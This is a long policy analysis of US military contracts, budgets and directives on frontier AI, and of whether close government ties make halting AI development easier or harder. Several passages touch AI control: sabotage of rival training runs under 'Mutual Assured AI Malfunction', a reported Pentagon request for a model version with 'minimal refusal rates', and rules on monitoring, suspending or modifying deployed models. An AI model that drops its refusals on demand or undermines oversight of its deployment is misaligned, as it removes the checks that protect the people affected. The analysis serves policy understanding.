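Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Aschenbrenner about control. They warn against a Manhattan Project for AI, in which Washington would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry, to send chips to a secret desert compound. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would see the project as a bid for world dominance and try to stop it.

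*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a different source of delay, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power deters the others from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A government could start by spying, then corrupt a training run or hack a data center's cooling system, and in the extreme case attack the building. According to the paper, this could produce a standoff that postpones superintelligence. Pentagon contracts play almost no part in that account, because the pressure to stop comes from a foreign government. Close supervision at home might still help, since the paper recommends making it possible for rivals to distinguish a dangerous training project from ordinary AI services, and a government that knew its own developers well could prove the difference more easily.

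Other writers expect control without ownership, often under the name "soft nationalization". The Cairo Review describes three stages:

- In the first, the government gains visibility, through model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters.
- In the second, it gains a say over what companies may do, including access to training runs and restrictions on risky releases.
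- In the third, it brings the developers into its operations through classified work, priority access to hardware and dependence on what it buys.

If events followed that order, the government would gain the power to stop a release before it came to rely on the models. The United States instead reached parts of the third stage while much of the second was still missing. A month after the classified-network agreements, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up only a voluntary route for developers to give the government access 30 days before release.

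The government may not want the power to halt AI development. In a comment on *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author wrote that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington is probably interested in only certain types of control. Guaranteed access for soldiers and protection from spies are types of control that would not, by themselves, let officials stop a training run.

The events of June 2026 show that Washington can stop a deployment when it chooses, but they are weaker evidence that military ties make this possible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models was an export control directive. Officials used trade law against a company that the Pentagon had already excluded. OpenAI, which had an agreement with the Pentagon, received a milder request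 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI got gentler treatment because it was a Pentagon supplier, and officials may have thought the models carried different risks.

The best reply to the third objection is that a state able to stop a company may prefer to use its technology. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because it could help hackers. The Cairo Review notes reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. When Michael confirmed in May that Anthropic was still barred as a supply-chain risk, he called Mythos a "separate national security moment". President Trump, asked about a future deal with the company, said, "We want the smartest people." The danger that would justify halting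 a model can also make it attractive to a military, and officials may then keep the model from everyone else and describe that as a safety measure.

Also, the June memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A developer that found a serious flaw in its model therefore could not withdraw it from military networks on its own authority. Only the government could switch the model off, even though the company might notice the danger first. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, and if the government held shares in them, it would lose money by stopping them.

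Closer ties can therefore make a government more able to order a halt but less willing to do so. Which effect is stronger may depend on timing. Officials who gain access to the developers' work before the armed forces rely on it have bargaining power and would lose little from a halt.

### The factual questions that divide these views

Large Pentagon obligations that Congress renewed every year would undermine the claim that the agreements are small and short. Small obligations would not refute lock-in, though, because cheap software can still be hard to do without. Spending is also a poor test of the China argument, because if that argument is right, spending would rise whether or not the contracts cause anything.

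Totals of users and prompts don't show how deeply the military relies on frontier models. It would help to know which missions would stop without one, which would only slow down, and whether units still practice working without one. If a shutdown would mean staff spend a few more hours drafting each week, S is small and the worry about military reliance is much weaker. If it would delay intelligence that commanders need the same day, the low price of the contract is irrelevant.

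Anthropic's removal is the best available test of how fast the Pentagon can replace a supplier. In September 2026 officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October, but in late October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. Ending a company's access doesn't show that the Pentagon lost little by switching unless the replacements match that company's quality. Even a perfect switch would not show what would happen if every supplier had to stop at once.

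The best way to tell rivalry from reliance is to look at how governments respond when someone proposes a halt. A government can refuse for either reason, and officials may cite China when they are really protecting a program, so comparing cases is more telling than relying on stated reasons. Rivalry is the more likely cause if the armed forces hardly use a technology and the government still refuses to halt it while a rival continues. Reliance is more likely if the rival agrees to stop and defense officials still object, citing work their units can no longer do without AI. If a government used its access to a developer to stop a dangerous training run, and then did not use the model itself, that would be good evidence that close ties can help.

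## How much money the Pentagon has committed

Skeptics call the Pentagon's AI agreements small, a claim that can be partly checked against public records. Those records show obligations of about $8 million in all on the four contracts the Pentagon signed with frontier developers in 2025. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $100 billion for drones and AI computing, but Congress had enacted none of it by early December.

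Nearly all of the $100 billion would go to drones, buildings and chips, while the contracts pay for AI software, which here means models and the tools companies build on them. The table lists the three categories separately.

| Fiscal year | Category | Requested | Enacted | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All three | — | — | — |
| 2025 | Drones and autonomy | — | — | — |
| 2025 | Computing infrastructure | — | $0 in the "sovereign AI" line | $0 in that line |
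| 2025 | AI software | — | — | About $8 million on the four contracts |
| 2026 | Drones and autonomy | About $13.2 billion | $225.9 million for one drone office; total — | — |
| 2026 | Computing infrastructure | — | $0 in the "sovereign AI" line | $0 in that line |
| 2026 | AI software | $200 million | — | — |
| 2027 | Drones and autonomy | $54.6 billion for the same office | Stopgap funding only | — |
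| 2027 | Computing infrastructure | $46 billion | None | None |
| 2027 | AI software | — | Stopgap funding only | — |

A dash means reports on these budgets give no separate figure. The fiscal 2026 request was the first with a dedicated line for AI and autonomy, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Earlier AI spending was included in the budgets of other programs, so these records can't show how fast it grew before then.

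### What the 2026 request was for

The 2026 budget line was $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion, or 70 percent, was for aerial drones. The Pentagon asked for another $1.7 billion for maritime systems, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles, which brings the total for vehicles to about $12 billion. Another $1.2 billion was for software and "cross-domain integration", which means getting aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles to work together.

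CDO Magazine lists $200 million for "AI and automation technologies" separately. This is probably part of the $13.4 billion headline figure, because the other items add up to only $13.2 billion. If so, AI software alone made up about 1.5 percent of the request. Counting the integration money as AI software would raise the share to about 10 percent, but much of that money may pay for vehicle software unrelated to language models.

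The ceilings of the four contracts total $800 million. Spread over two years, that would be $400 million a year, twice the whole budget line for AI and automation. Officials either expected to find money elsewhere in the budget or did not expect to reach the ceilings soon.

### The 2027 requests

The largest request for 2027 was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, which took over Replicator, a Biden-era program for buying thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and for 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, with $1 billion in the ordinary budget and $53.6 billion in reconciliation money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

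That is an increase of more than 24,000 percent, which exaggerates how fast military drone spending was growing. DAWG was a small new office in 2026, and in 2027 it would handle money for programs that the armed services largely carry out. The two years' requests for all such weapons are a more useful comparison. According to figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons in 2026 and roughly $75 billion, about four and a half times as much, for a similar group of programs in 2027.

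Jay Hurst, then the acting Pentagon comptroller, gave reporters three reasons for putting so much of this into reconciliation: officials would have more freedom over when to obligate the money, the increases were one-time, and the technology was changing quickly. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who briefed alongside him, said the Pentagon was not choosing one design to "procure it forever". Both men described a temporary surge, but a large drone fleet needs spare parts, new software and replacements, which the Pentagon would have to pay for every year.

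It is unclear how much of the drone money would reach a frontier developer. Hurst said DAWG was testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies, and software that coordinates many drones could use a general-purpose model. If it did, a pause in training could disrupt the Pentagon's drone plans.

The $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure depends entirely on reconciliation. Its largest known part is the "AI Arsenal", a $29.5 billion plan described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon would build secure data centers at several sites and fill them with supercomputers and graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. An official told DefenseScoop that the equipment would also support AI in the rest of the federal government.

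Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a procurement line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", where "sovereign" means the government owns and controls the equipment. The line had no money in 2025 or 2026, and the whole 2027 request relies on reconciliation.

The $4.2 billion is probably part of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. MeriTalk places that $46 billion, along with $53.6 billion for drones, in a $102.5 billion group for new technology and autonomous systems. That leaves only $2.9 billion in the group, too little for a separate $4.2 billion line. The $4.2 billion could belong to another part of the reconciliation request, such as the $113.1 billion for the defense industrial base, but that seems less likely for a line about AI computing.

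VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* also supports this, reporting that the $46 billion covers both sovereign infrastructure and the AI Arsenal. The confirmation is weak because VOI, an Indonesian outlet, was relaying RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Adding the two figures to get $50 billion probably counts some money twice. If VOI is right, the AI Arsenal and the procurement line together account for about $34 billion of the request, and the purpose of the other $12 billion is less clear.

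If the Pentagon owned its data centers, it could run several companies' models on them, which might make it easier to drop one. If a halt switched off every developer's models, the chips would be used far less, and officials would have to explain why they had just bought them. A pause in training would cause less difficulty, because the chips could still run existing models.

### What the appropriators provided

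The House Appropriations Committee's bill includes $1 billion for DAWG, which matches the ordinary part of the request. The committee left the other $53.6 billion requested for DAWG to a separate reconciliation law, an approach it criticized. The bill also includes $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against small drones. The committee approved the bill 34 to 27 along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

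Senate appropriators tried to save part of the plan by moving it into the ordinary budget. The defense bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on November 16 includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted through reconciliation. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, drones and defenses against them would get $6.2 billion, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

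The Senate bill leaves little money for the AI data centers. It provides $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and the $3 billion for DAWG. If all of this counts toward the $69 billion, about $10 billion remains for everything else. Even if all of that went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion. To make room for the transfer, the senators cut shipbuilding and research accounts, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*.

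The data centers therefore still depend mostly on a reconciliation bill, which looks unlikely to pass. In June Senator Mitch McConnell, whose name is on the Senate defense bill, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill, according to a headline on the page of Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They take over in January and will have little reason to use the fast-track reconciliation procedure for President Trump's defense plan. After meetings in November, Senate Republicans were also open to working with Democrats on defense money instead of pursuing a party-line bill, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

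The ordinary yearly spending bills were stuck too. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The government was running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at about the previous year's level, and it was due to expire on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the yearly bills, only about another extension into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

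In early December negotiators were nearing agreement on a funding extension into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. They disagreed mainly over how to restrict the war against Iran. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, still hoped for a package covering the rest of the fiscal year.

An extension would hold back the programs that planned to grow most. At its 2026 level, DAWG would have about $113 million for October through March, and less if any of its 2026 money came from reconciliation. The sovereign AI line had no money in 2026, so there is no funding to extend. The White House has asked for exceptions, including $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programs, but the requests described in IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* do not include AI data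 centers.

A longer freeze is possible. In fiscal 2025 the military operated under a continuing resolution for a full year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said in November that the risk of another full-year resolution had risen.

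### The four 2025 contracts

The Pentagon's central office for adopting AI, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), signed the contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract had what CDAO called "a $200M ceiling". Breaking Defense pointed out at the time, in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, that the four contracts would total $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option.

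OpenAI's contract came first. In June 2025 the Pentagon published a notice putting its value at $200,000,000, of which it obligated $1,999,998 at signing. HigherGov, a database of federal contract records, still showed $2.0 million in total obligations when the record was last modified in March 2026. By then officials had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the contract's recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

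The other three contracts also had about $2 million obligated each. The July 2025 notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) lists an initial obligation of $1,999,998 for Google. The notice in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) lists the same sum for AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the company through which xAI signed. The remaining contract, by elimination Anthropic's, had $2.0 million obligated in August 2025, according to HigherGov. Known obligations on the four contracts therefore total about $8 million, or 1 percent of their combined ceilings.

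That figure is the minimum the Pentagon has spent on frontier AI. The records other than OpenAI's date from July and August 2025, and officials may have added money since. The military can also pay for the same models through a cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir, and spending on classified work may not appear in public records.

Even the full ceilings are small compared with the developers' revenue. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) put the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's award at 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company claimed at the time. Annual recurring revenue is what a company would take in over a year if its current subscriptions and other repeat sales continued. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's had reached nearly $70 billion, a figure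 OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, the ceiling is about 0.3 percent of that revenue, and the $2 million in recorded obligations is about 0.003 percent.

When the Pentagon canceled its contract with Anthropic in February, Fortune (2026) also compared the contract's value with the company's revenue. Anthropic was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year, so the full $200 million ceiling was about 1 percent of the total. Fortune did not consider the loss a huge blow. According to the public record, Anthropic had secured only a small part of the $200 million by then.

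These ratios make it unlikely that a developer would fight a halt mainly to protect its Pentagon income. A broad halt would threaten nearly all of its other revenue, which is a much stronger reason to resist. The award was useful to OpenAI beyond the money, because the company used it to launch OpenAI for Government, which coordinates its existing and future public-sector work. Breaking Defense took the launch as a sign that OpenAI expected more contracts.

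Spending can also understate how much the government uses a model, because developers have sold to it at nominal prices. GSA (2025), the agency that negotiates many purchases for the rest of the government, announced in September 2025 that federal agencies could have xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per organization. At that price, an agency could use Grok daily in every office while spending almost nothing on it. A year later, GSA announced discounted ChatGPT access priced by consumption. If more agencies pay that way, spending will become a better guide to use.

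### Why a war can drain the money for AI software

Congress divides the Pentagon's money into accounts by purpose. Research accounts pay for new technology, procurement accounts for equipment, and operation and maintenance accounts for day-to-day needs such as fuel, repairs, training and many services. Commands often buy AI software as a recurring service, so it competes with flight hours and spare parts for operation and maintenance money.

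Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that the war with Iran has reduced the money available for AI command software. His company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges his commercial interest in the funding he asks for. He writes that the Pentagon has created a special account for software, but that it remains a limited pilot and most command tools still depend on operating money.

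The war began on February 28, 2026. By May, Hurst put its cost at $29 billion, a figure the Pentagon called incomplete, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion. The Navy's top officer said the service was already cutting training exercises, flight hours and recruit instruction. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defense. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software in the request. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy.

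Other sources support his account of the strain, but not his account of its effect on AI software. The emergency request was still unresolved when Congress left for the November elections, according to Legal 500. The Senate Appropriations Committee put $1.7 billion into its 2027 bill to cover an expected fuel shortfall and $1.9 billion for urgent readiness needs. The 2025 contracts with the four developers drew on research money, so a shortfall in the operating account would not directly affect them.

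The order in which commanders cut spending is useful evidence of how much they depend on AI. A commander who cancels an AI subscription to keep pilots flying is treating the software as a convenience. Grounding aircraft to keep paying for it would be a strong sign that staff could no longer work without it, even if the subscription cost little.

### Private data centers on Army land

The Army is also making land available for AI, a commitment that barely appears in AI spending figures. In March 2026, following an executive order from President Trump, it picked companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, DefenseScoop reported. The Army is using its Enhanced Use Lease program, in which a private developer builds at its own expense on land the military does not currently need and pays rent in cash or in services to the base. The leases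 can last decades.

Congress doesn't need to renew a lease like this each year, so the lease could long outlast a contract with a model developer. Depending on the terms, a later government that wanted the land back might have to negotiate with the tenant or compensate it. But the lease ties the Army to a building, not to any particular AI model. A data center can also host ordinary business computing, so the lease could stay in force after an order to switch off frontier models, though the tenant would lose some customers and the base might lose some rent. The Army selects a company before signing a final lease, so the March announcement alone doesn't show how far the Army is bound.

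### Which sums could bind a later government

The largest binding commitments come from the 2025 reconciliation law. According to *What You Need to Know about Pentagon and Military-Related Spending* (Gledhill, 2025), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, the law gave $156 billion to national defense, which was unusual for a reconciliation law. The Pentagon's share was $152.4 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that officials had obligated only half of it almost a year after passage. By the end of September 2026, they had obligated $148.5 billion, or 97.5 percent, according to a statement by Hurst reported by ExecutiveGov.

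Most of that money would already be under contract when a new Congress took office, but little of it is clearly for AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC/HASC Defense Reconciliation Overview* lists $29 billion for shipbuilding and the maritime industry, some of it for autonomous vessels, $25 billion for Golden Dome, and $9 billion for service members' pay, housing and other benefits. ExecutiveGov reported obligations by military department, not by technology, so its figures can't be used to determine how much went to drones or AI software.

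When the government ends a contract early, it usually has to pay for finished work and the cost of winding down. That bill would be trivial for a frontier AI contract with $2 million obligated, but much larger for a half-built data center or drone production line.

The 2027 requests are not binding because Congress has not enacted them. If Congress passes no reconciliation law, the Pentagon will not get the $46 billion it requested for AI infrastructure or most of the drone money, except for anything that appropriators move into the ordinary budget. Defense officials said in the spring that they were ready to adjust if the $350 billion did not come through, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.

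Money that Congress has approved can still expire before anyone spends it. Operating money normally expires after one year and research money after two. A president can also propose canceling funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire while Congress is still considering the proposal, which is called a pocket rescission. The Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees consider this illegal, and Akin expects them to insist on restricting it. A restriction would make it harder for any president to withhold approved money, including money for AI.

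Loans would give the government a different kind of stake in the industry, because it would share the loss if a halt bankrupted a chip manufacturer that owed it money. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to manufacturers of critical technology, and the 2027 request included $20.2 billion for it, nearly all through reconciliation. The office will have some money even if that request fails, because officials held back part of the 2025 law's funds for it and two other offices.

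The new Congress could put some pressure on these commitments. Democrats have promised to closely oversee Pentagon contracts and investments made in the administration's first two years, according to Legal 500. Their inquiries could reveal what the classified AI agreements cost.

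## What the contracts require and where the models run

The cost of the classified agreements is still secret, but a lawsuit has made some contract terms public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Officials blacked out large parts before releasing them.

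The contract documents are better evidence of dependence than the spending figures because they describe the companies' work for the military. But they mostly cover prototypes, and the evidence on models in daily use comes from two 2026 policy documents and from official statements and press reports about particular systems.

### What the four companies agreed to do

CDAO signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025 and announced the other three in mid-July. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) called them two-year contracts. But the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, about a year after signing, and officials later moved it to June 2027, so the second year was probably an option the Pentagon could have declined.

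The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields ranging from combat to logistics. CDAO was most interested in "agentic" AI, which acts on its plans. In Breaking Defense's example, a generative model planning a vacation suggests an itinerary and hotels, while an agent also books the rooms with your credit card. The prototypes' stated purpose is so broad that outsiders can't tell from it which missions would come to need the models.

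All four agreements have a two-way information-sharing clause. The Pentagon can give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief officials on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join tabletop exercises, in which people play through a simulated crisis.

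The Pentagon takes advice from companies that sell AI on how much of it to adopt. Military suppliers have long advised their customers, and nobody else knows these models as well. But a planner who hears what next year's model should be able to do may start planning around it, and a pause in training would then deprive the military of capabilities it was counting on.

The companies must also forecast the risks of future models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". In principle, this clause could make a halt easier, because officials would get early warning from the people most likely to see a danger first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts it will work that way. She told The Intercept that the developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an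 AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessments instead.

She criticizes two kinds of forecast that would affect a halt differently. Warnings about an arms race would raise R, the position officials expect to lose if rivals carry on. Warnings of catastrophe, which she also considers speculative and self-serving, would raise G, the danger a halt would avoid.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, said the papers show company engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The clauses that The Intercept quotes describe the work more generally, as refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", which could include targeting but doesn't have to.

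### How OpenAI's contract grew

As the prototype work went on, the Pentagon and the companies amended the agreements to add new products. Officials blacked out the descriptions of these products, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality.

The record is fullest for OpenAI, which received a prototype award in June 2025. On February 6, 2026, both sides signed a document indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract, labeled P00003. Another version, dated February 27, covers classified networks. OpenAI thus went from a prototype to classified military systems in about eight months by amending one agreement. A small award can become valuable this way without a new competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the February deal "definitely rushed". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*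 reported that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk hours before the deal, and that President Trump announced airstrikes on Iran less than a day after Altman made the deal public.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the P00003 document calls for a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models decline some requests, and soldiers who ask about weapons as part of their work will presumably be refused more often than most people.

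OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document was an early draft that the Pentagon had proposed, and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says the document is a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the papers it received carries a draft label. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

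In its denial, OpenAI confirmed that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but it remains uncertain whether the clause was ever in force.

The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals is slightly relevant to a halt, because a refusal stops a model from doing a task without anyone ordering it to stop. A version customized for the Pentagon would also be harder to replace, because a rival would have to adapt its own model before it could match what users had.

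In the February 27 version, OpenAI agreed to place its engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world. If OpenAI left or had to stop, the military would lose the engineers' help along with the software.

That version also has a section headed "System Oversight", which officials blacked out entirely. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but the Pentagon has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. The blacked-out section or the unreleased agreements could include terms on who may monitor or suspend a model.

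According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. OpenAI operates and can update the "safety stack", the filters that check how people use the model. Safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

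If this account is accurate, OpenAI kept real control over a model in military use, including the ability to make it refuse more. President Trump's June memorandum restricts such control by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell says it expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. OpenAI might then need the government's permission to tighten its own filters.

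### The 30-day rule

The first of the two policy documents is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. By contrast, after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a Pentagon group called Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months on studies before it endorsed generative AI.

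Hegseth's order told CDAO to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment of the newest models within 30 days. It gave no date for having the schedule in place and named no penalty for missing it. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* overstated this as a mandate that the models "must be deployed" in that time. The order's firmest provision makes deployment speed a leading criterion in future purchases of models.

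Even as a goal, the rule changes what a pause in training would cost. Suppose developers improve their models at a steady rate, and each new model reaches the military L months after its release. If a pause stops new releases, the models already released will keep arriving for another L months. After t months, the military is therefore missing

t − L

months of progress, compared with a world without the pause. While t is smaller than L, it is missing nothing. The table gives the result for three delays.

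| Delay before the military gets a model | Missing after 6 months of pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 6 months of progress |
| 6 months | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 month | 5 | 11 | 23 |

Newer AI companies say they once waited about 18 months to get onto classified networks. A military with that delay could keep adopting newer models through a one-year pause, because it would still be catching up. A military that meets the 30-day goal would have no newer models to adopt after the first month. Faster adoption can therefore make a military more dependent on continued development, even if every model in service keeps running.

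This argument is limited because public releases trigger the 30-day rule. If developers stopped releasing models, the Pentagon would have nothing new to field and would break no rule. Hegseth ordered his staff to keep up, but the order doesn't require anyone to keep training models. A pause would hurt the armed forces only to the extent that they had planned on better models. The rule also doesn't cover models that developers withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

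The Pentagon was also slow to add new suppliers in the months after Hegseth set the goal. When it launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said other companies' models would soon join Google's, but the next two arrived almost nine months later. This suggests that many users were still in the middle row of the table at best. It doesn't prove the Pentagon missed its goal, because adding a supplier takes longer than updating a model already in place.

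### Other orders in the January strategy

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's cost-assessment office to review exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI" for possible changes in their funding. An armed force stays able to work without AI by practicing its older skills, and a commander who plans a week of training without AI now has a financial reason to reconsider. Commanders can still rehearse losing a model during an exercise that uses AI, which may be the better test, though Hegseth did not ask for that.

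He also told CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system, and to base future funding mainly on usage and the systems' effect on missions. Offices that want to keep a tool therefore have reason to use it often. The same strategy calls for redesigning work as if today's AI had existed when the Pentagon set up its procedures. Where this happens, the old procedure may no longer be available as a fallback.

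Other parts, however, require program managers to publish enough about how their systems connect for another company to plug in a replacement "without prime contractor support". That could weaken Palantir's hold on Maven.

Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", which is the most revealing statement about the prospects of a halt. Alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. In the terms of the inequality, he set R above G as policy. He did so in January, before most of the models now on the Pentagon's networks arrived, so reliance on them can't fully explain his choice. The strategy describes military AI as a race, which fits the view that rivalry led to the contracts.

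In his memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo binds only the Pentagon, and a later secretary could withdraw it, but the contract terms it leads to are harder to undo.

### Memorandum 11

On June 5, President Trump signed the second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which extends much of the Pentagon's approach to the intelligence agencies and other national security offices. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" but sets no number of days for fielding new ones. It also gives agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff.

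A pause in training would shrink this gap, because agencies could catch up while the public models stayed the same. An official who resisted a pause therefore could not cite the 120-day instruction as a reason, but would have a stronger argument in the memorandum's stated purpose. Trump wanted a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" and tools that are certain to be available when they matter most. The memorandum leaves the government free to disable a system, but a court or Congress that ordered a developer to switch off its models during a war would still be severing that supply chain.

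Several other instructions would spread AI more widely. Within 90 days, White House officials and agencies were to draw up a plan for more computing power, including secure AI facilities, though only if Congress provides the money. Agencies had 120 days to start sharing models and data and to develop a training course for staff. A model that several agencies share is harder to withdraw, because each agency has to find a substitute.

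The memorandum also orders work that would make stopping easier. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must fund research on control and write common testing methods. Better monitoring would help officials stop one faulty system without giving up the rest, so they might see less need for a general halt.

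Trump's memorandum also replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 in a single sentence. A successor could cancel Memorandum 11 just as easily, but that would not undo the habits and connections that agencies had built up under it.

### Where the models run

Military staff reach frontier models in three main settings, and the evidence about each is of a different kind.

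| Setting | Kind of work | Models | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Intelligence and targeting | Claude, then ChatGPT and Grok | Officials confirm the models; reports from unnamed sources describe wartime use |
| Other classified networks | Secret and more highly classified work | Claude first; eight companies approved in May 2026 | Announcements, with few details |
| GenAI.mil | Unclassified office work | Gemini; ChatGPT and Grok since August 31, 2026 | User counts and officials' comments |

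For well over a year, Claude was almost the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In March 2026 Space War described it as the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model and the only one then operating on classified systems. Anthropic had built a special version, Claude Gov, that handles classified material better than the public one. The commentator thezvi reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had its own filters and that Anthropic engineers helped to deploy it and could monitor queries. He relied partly on private sources, and the full contract is not public, so these details are less certain than Claude's presence on the networks.

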